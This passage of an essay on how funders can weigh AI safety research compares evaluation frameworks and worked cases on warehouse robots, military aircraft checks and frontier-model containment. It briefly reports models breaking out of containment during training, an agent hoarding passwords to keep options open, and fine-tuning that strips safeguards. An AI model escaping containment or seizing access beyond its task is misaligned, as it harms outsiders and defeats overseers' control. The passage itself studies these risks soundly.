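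Their test first measures how much a method improves some safety goal, then how much it improves a standard indicator of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs or reward in Atari games. This test measures the effect of a single method, whereas Ren and colleagues' correlations compared many finished models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika built the test into a worksheet of 15 questions that researchers answer about their own papers. Eight concern long-term effects, such as which disaster the work could prevent and whether it relies on people never making mistakes. Six concern the balance between safety and capability, and one of these requires researchers to describe how their work could hasten dangerous AI. The last is open-ended. To use the worksheet, a funder would need experiments that report both safety and capability, and applicants who answer candidly.

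Safe exploration does poorly on the capability questions. Researchers must tick a box if their work helps with any of a long list of general abilities, including planning, optimisation and sequential decision making. Reinforcement learning is a way of making sequential decisions, so a strict reader could tick that box for nearly every paper in the field. The *Guardian* shield would also do poorly on the Atari measure, because it raised the scores.

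A method that gives up performance, like the Lagrangian penalties in Safety Gym, adds nothing to capability, but few companies would choose it. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat strong competitive pressure against a method as evidence that it isn't viable unless regulations require it. Their example is adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. Most users do without it. To do well on the whole worksheet, a method has to roughly preserve performance, and few of the methods tested on robots do.

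Another weakness is that researchers assess their own work. In one worksheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess a paper they wrote with others, which introduced 25 text adventure games partly to help people measure progress in safe exploration. To finish its experiments sooner, the team modified a widely used software library to make a language model produce text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributed to capability research, but leave the box unticked because the change was minor and other tools offered similar speed. They may well be right, but Christiano defended his work on human feedback with the same argument, and researchers have an obvious reason to believe it about their own papers.

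#### When safety and capability come together

Some work improves both safety and capabilities, however carefully researchers design it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a system that plans further ahead, which can reach harder goals and may also avoid actions it can't undo. They say researchers can measure the two effects instead of arguing about them. They show that some methods make image classifiers better at recognising unfamiliar inputs without making them much more accurate.

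That is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety and capability always increase together, but it gives less guidance when a technique increases both. For instance, a funder who paid for the algorithm in Wendl and colleagues' race car would get extra performance along with the safety.

A method can also reduce one danger while increasing another. In a forum post that reviews safety research area by area, Hendrycks and a co-author discuss training systems to prefer states that are easy to reverse. Current methods do this by training systems to keep many options open, which might also encourage them to seek power. A Mars rover that keeps a way back is harmless, but an AI agent on a company's network might keep its options open by holding on to passwords it no longer needs.

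The worksheet has no question about how much people will use the product. A safety constraint can lead companies to use a robot in many more warehouses without making it more skilled. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the objection that safety work will create a false impression of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, and that the field should guard against false security in future. Their reply doesn't cover a company that sells more robots because the robots really have become safer.

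### Listing what could go wrong

The approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) requires less measurement. Critch and Krueger describe 29 directions for AI research that might help prevent human extinction, and discuss possible harmful side effects of each. They write that if they had listed only directions with no such side effects, "the result would have been a very empty document".

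They offer these side effects as warnings rather than forecasts. They think it is very difficult to predict whether a line of research will increase risk, but that researchers may still be able to steer it if they keep the possible harms in mind. This is a second reply to the Ufimtsev objection, since people can take precautions without knowing exactly what will go wrong. But it helps only people who keep some control over the work. Ufimtsev had no say in what American engineers did with his book, and the inventor of a published algorithm has no more say in how others use it.

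A funder following Critch and Krueger would ask how someone could misapply the technique, what would happen if people used it too early, and whether it would still work on much more powerful systems. They think a technique that works now and fails later could give people a false sense of security. Answering these questions takes expert knowledge and some imagination but no experiments, so a funder can ask them before the research starts. But nearly every project has some possible side effect, so a funder can't use a list of them to decide when to refuse. Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary".

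### Nielsen's case against safety that sells

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes much further and argues that much of the work on aligning AI has made a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence (systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks) more likely. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would provide, whether people or the systems themselves use it. A better understanding of biology, for example, makes it easier to design both medicines and weapons. He fears that faster science will uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity.

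He argues that alignment doesn't remove this danger, because other people can strip out the safeguards or build systems without them. He cites research in which a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. He also argues that alignment makes AI products more attractive to customers and more acceptable to governments, which brings in money and speeds up development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

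Nielsen calls such work *market-supplied safety*, because companies will pay for it out of self-interest, and he advises people to leave it to those companies. He judges any project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governing and defending against dangerous technology.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment is exactly what matters. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that it will always attract plenty of money. He conceded that alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely, even though it has also brought such a system closer.

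Companies may not supply enough of every kind of alignment, however. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that markets provide safety well when customers suffer the harm soon and can see what caused it. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with air pollution. A chatbot that insults its users loses customers within days, so its maker will fix it. But a model that breaks into another company's computers during training harms someone who isn't a customer. Nielsen's distinction therefore makes his argument much weaker against research on harms that markets handle badly than against other safety research.

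He also compares aligning a superintelligence to making matches safe. Cities control fire through building materials, alarms and inspections, and he thinks people should protect the world from AI in a similar way. But safe exploration mostly concerns accidents that happen while a system is learning, and safeguards elsewhere would not prevent those.

Nielsen writes "I wish I knew" about what people should do instead of alignment, and he worries that defensive work will increasingly depend on AI and so strengthen the same companies. His argument also depends on AI becoming superintelligent, since a robot that carries bins more safely won't help anyone discover a new weapon.

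### Three uses compared

The cases below make the four approaches easier to compare. None of these researchers discussed the cases, so applying the approaches to them is an inference.

One example is a warehouse robot that keeps learning at a customer's site, within a limit on how often it may come too close to people. The limit acts directly on the cause of collisions, and anyone can count collisions, so it meets two of Sandberg's conditions. Few robots yet learn among staff, so the protection would also come early. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet, the result depends on whether the method also increases deliveries, which an experiment can measure. The most important side effect to list is that managers might assume that a limit on collisions also protects against dropped bins and battery fires. By Nielsen's distinction, the work should probably be left to the companies, because broken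 robots and injured staff soon cost them money.

**A run-time check for a military aircraft** can hand control back to a human pilot when an AI agent flies dangerously, as the X-62A's safety system does. It protects the crew and anyone under the flight path, but not the people whom such an aircraft might later attack. The check existed before the agents flew, as it should. It doesn't make the agent more skilled, but it speeds up testing, so the people running the programme learn faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss weapons first among possible hazards and mention AI air combat as an example of progress in deep reinforcement learning.

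People have often misjudged what a weapon would do. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, when asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, answered that it would make war impossible. An obvious side effect here is that an air force might trust the same check in an aircraft with nobody aboard to take over. An air force will also pay to protect its own pilots, so a charity has little reason to fund that work.

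**Containment of a frontier model in training.** Isolating a model protects everyone outside without changing the model, so it is a defensive technology. OpenAI strengthened its containment only after its models had broken out. Containment does well on the capability questions because it removes internet access, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list as a general ability. It does worse on competitive pressure, since OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage. Sandberg doubts that boxing in an unruly system will work as well as controlling its motivations. A technique that holds today's models may also fail on stronger ones. Outsiders bear much of the harm, so companies will probably spend too little on containment. But good containment allows training to continue, which is what Nielsen objects to.

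| Use | Where the approaches agree | Where they differ | Missing fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint for a warehouse robot | It prevents some collisions and leaves other accidents alone | Early protection is worth paying for on Sandberg's approach, but Nielsen's distinction leaves it to companies | Whether companies would let robots learn near staff without it |
| Run-time check for a military aircraft | It makes test flights safer but doesn't protect the people a weapon threatens | Protection came before flight, as Sandberg recommends, but faster weapons development counts against it on Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet | Whether the air force would have flown the agents without it, and what it builds next |
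| Containment of a frontier model | It protects outsiders and adds nothing to the model's abilities | It scores well on capability side effects, but Nielsen's argument counts the training it allows as a harm | How long the company would stop training without it |

The missing facts are all about what somebody would have done without the technique. Better laboratory experiments can't supply them, because those experiments test how well the technique works. Companies and air forces could supply them if a funder made doing so a condition of funding.

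### Four questions for a funder

None of these researchers proposed the test below. It combines their questions with what happened to robots, aircraft and chatbots.

1. **Who is exposed now?** If robots already learn near people, a better method can prevent injuries this year. If every robot is behind a fence and the method would remove the fence, any injuries it leads to will be new ones.
2. **What share of the risk does the method touch?** A method that prevents only collisions should get no credit for fires.
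3. **Is release waiting on it?** A funder can look for a launch that a regulator or safety review has stopped, and for similar products that already operate without the method.
4. **Would others do the work anyway?** If so, the money only brings the method forward by some number of years.

A small extension of the earlier exposure formula combines the answers. Let $H$ be the harm each year at present, $s$ the share of it that the method touches, and $c$ the fraction of that share it prevents. Let $g$ be the factor by which use grows because of the method, and $T$ the number of years by which the funding brings it forward. The funding then changes total harm by

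$$\Delta H = T\,H\,\big[(1-sc)\,g-1\big].$$

Suppose a group of warehouse robots injures 100 people a year. Collisions cause 60 of those injuries, and a new method prevents half of them. If use stays the same, injuries fall to 70 a year. If the method increases use by 20%, injuries fall only to 84, and funding that brings the method forward by two years prevents 32 injuries. If use grows by 50% instead, injuries rise to 105 a year, and the same funding causes 10 extra injuries. The method lowers total injuries only if use grows by less than about 43%.

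Like the earlier formula, this one leaves out accidents caused by whatever the robots replace. It also fails when nobody is exposed yet, because $H$ is then zero and the formula always gives zero.

For rare disasters, a funder can estimate the probability of failure instead of counting injuries. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. If containment gains one nine and a company responds by doing five times as many training runs, the expected number of escapes still halves. But if the company also uses the extra confidence to train a far more dangerous model, those fewer escapes could do more harm in total.

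The fourth question needs care when other funders have already turned a project down. Sandberg points out that a good project needs only one funder to recognise its value. But one funder's mistake is also enough to get a harmful project funded. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 65%. A funder in this position should find out why the others refused.

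The test works best for methods close to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every piece of research to be directly linked to an accident it prevents, because some work helps by making safety features cheaper or changing engineers' habits. They cite an estimate that about three quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A funder who supported only research on systems that already put people at risk would miss most of those decisions. For early research, the first question has to be who will be exposed when the method is ready, and the answer will be less certain.

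For warehouse robots, the test favours projects with companies whose machines already learn around staff. It gives a charity little reason to pay for the aircraft check, because the flights depended on independent control and the air force can afford to provide it. With frontier models, outsiders are already exposed and training has been delayed by the need for better containment, but the developers will build most of it themselves. A charity would probably do more good by funding work that developers have less reason to pay for, such as independent attempts to break the containment and a fast way to warn other companies when a model escapes.
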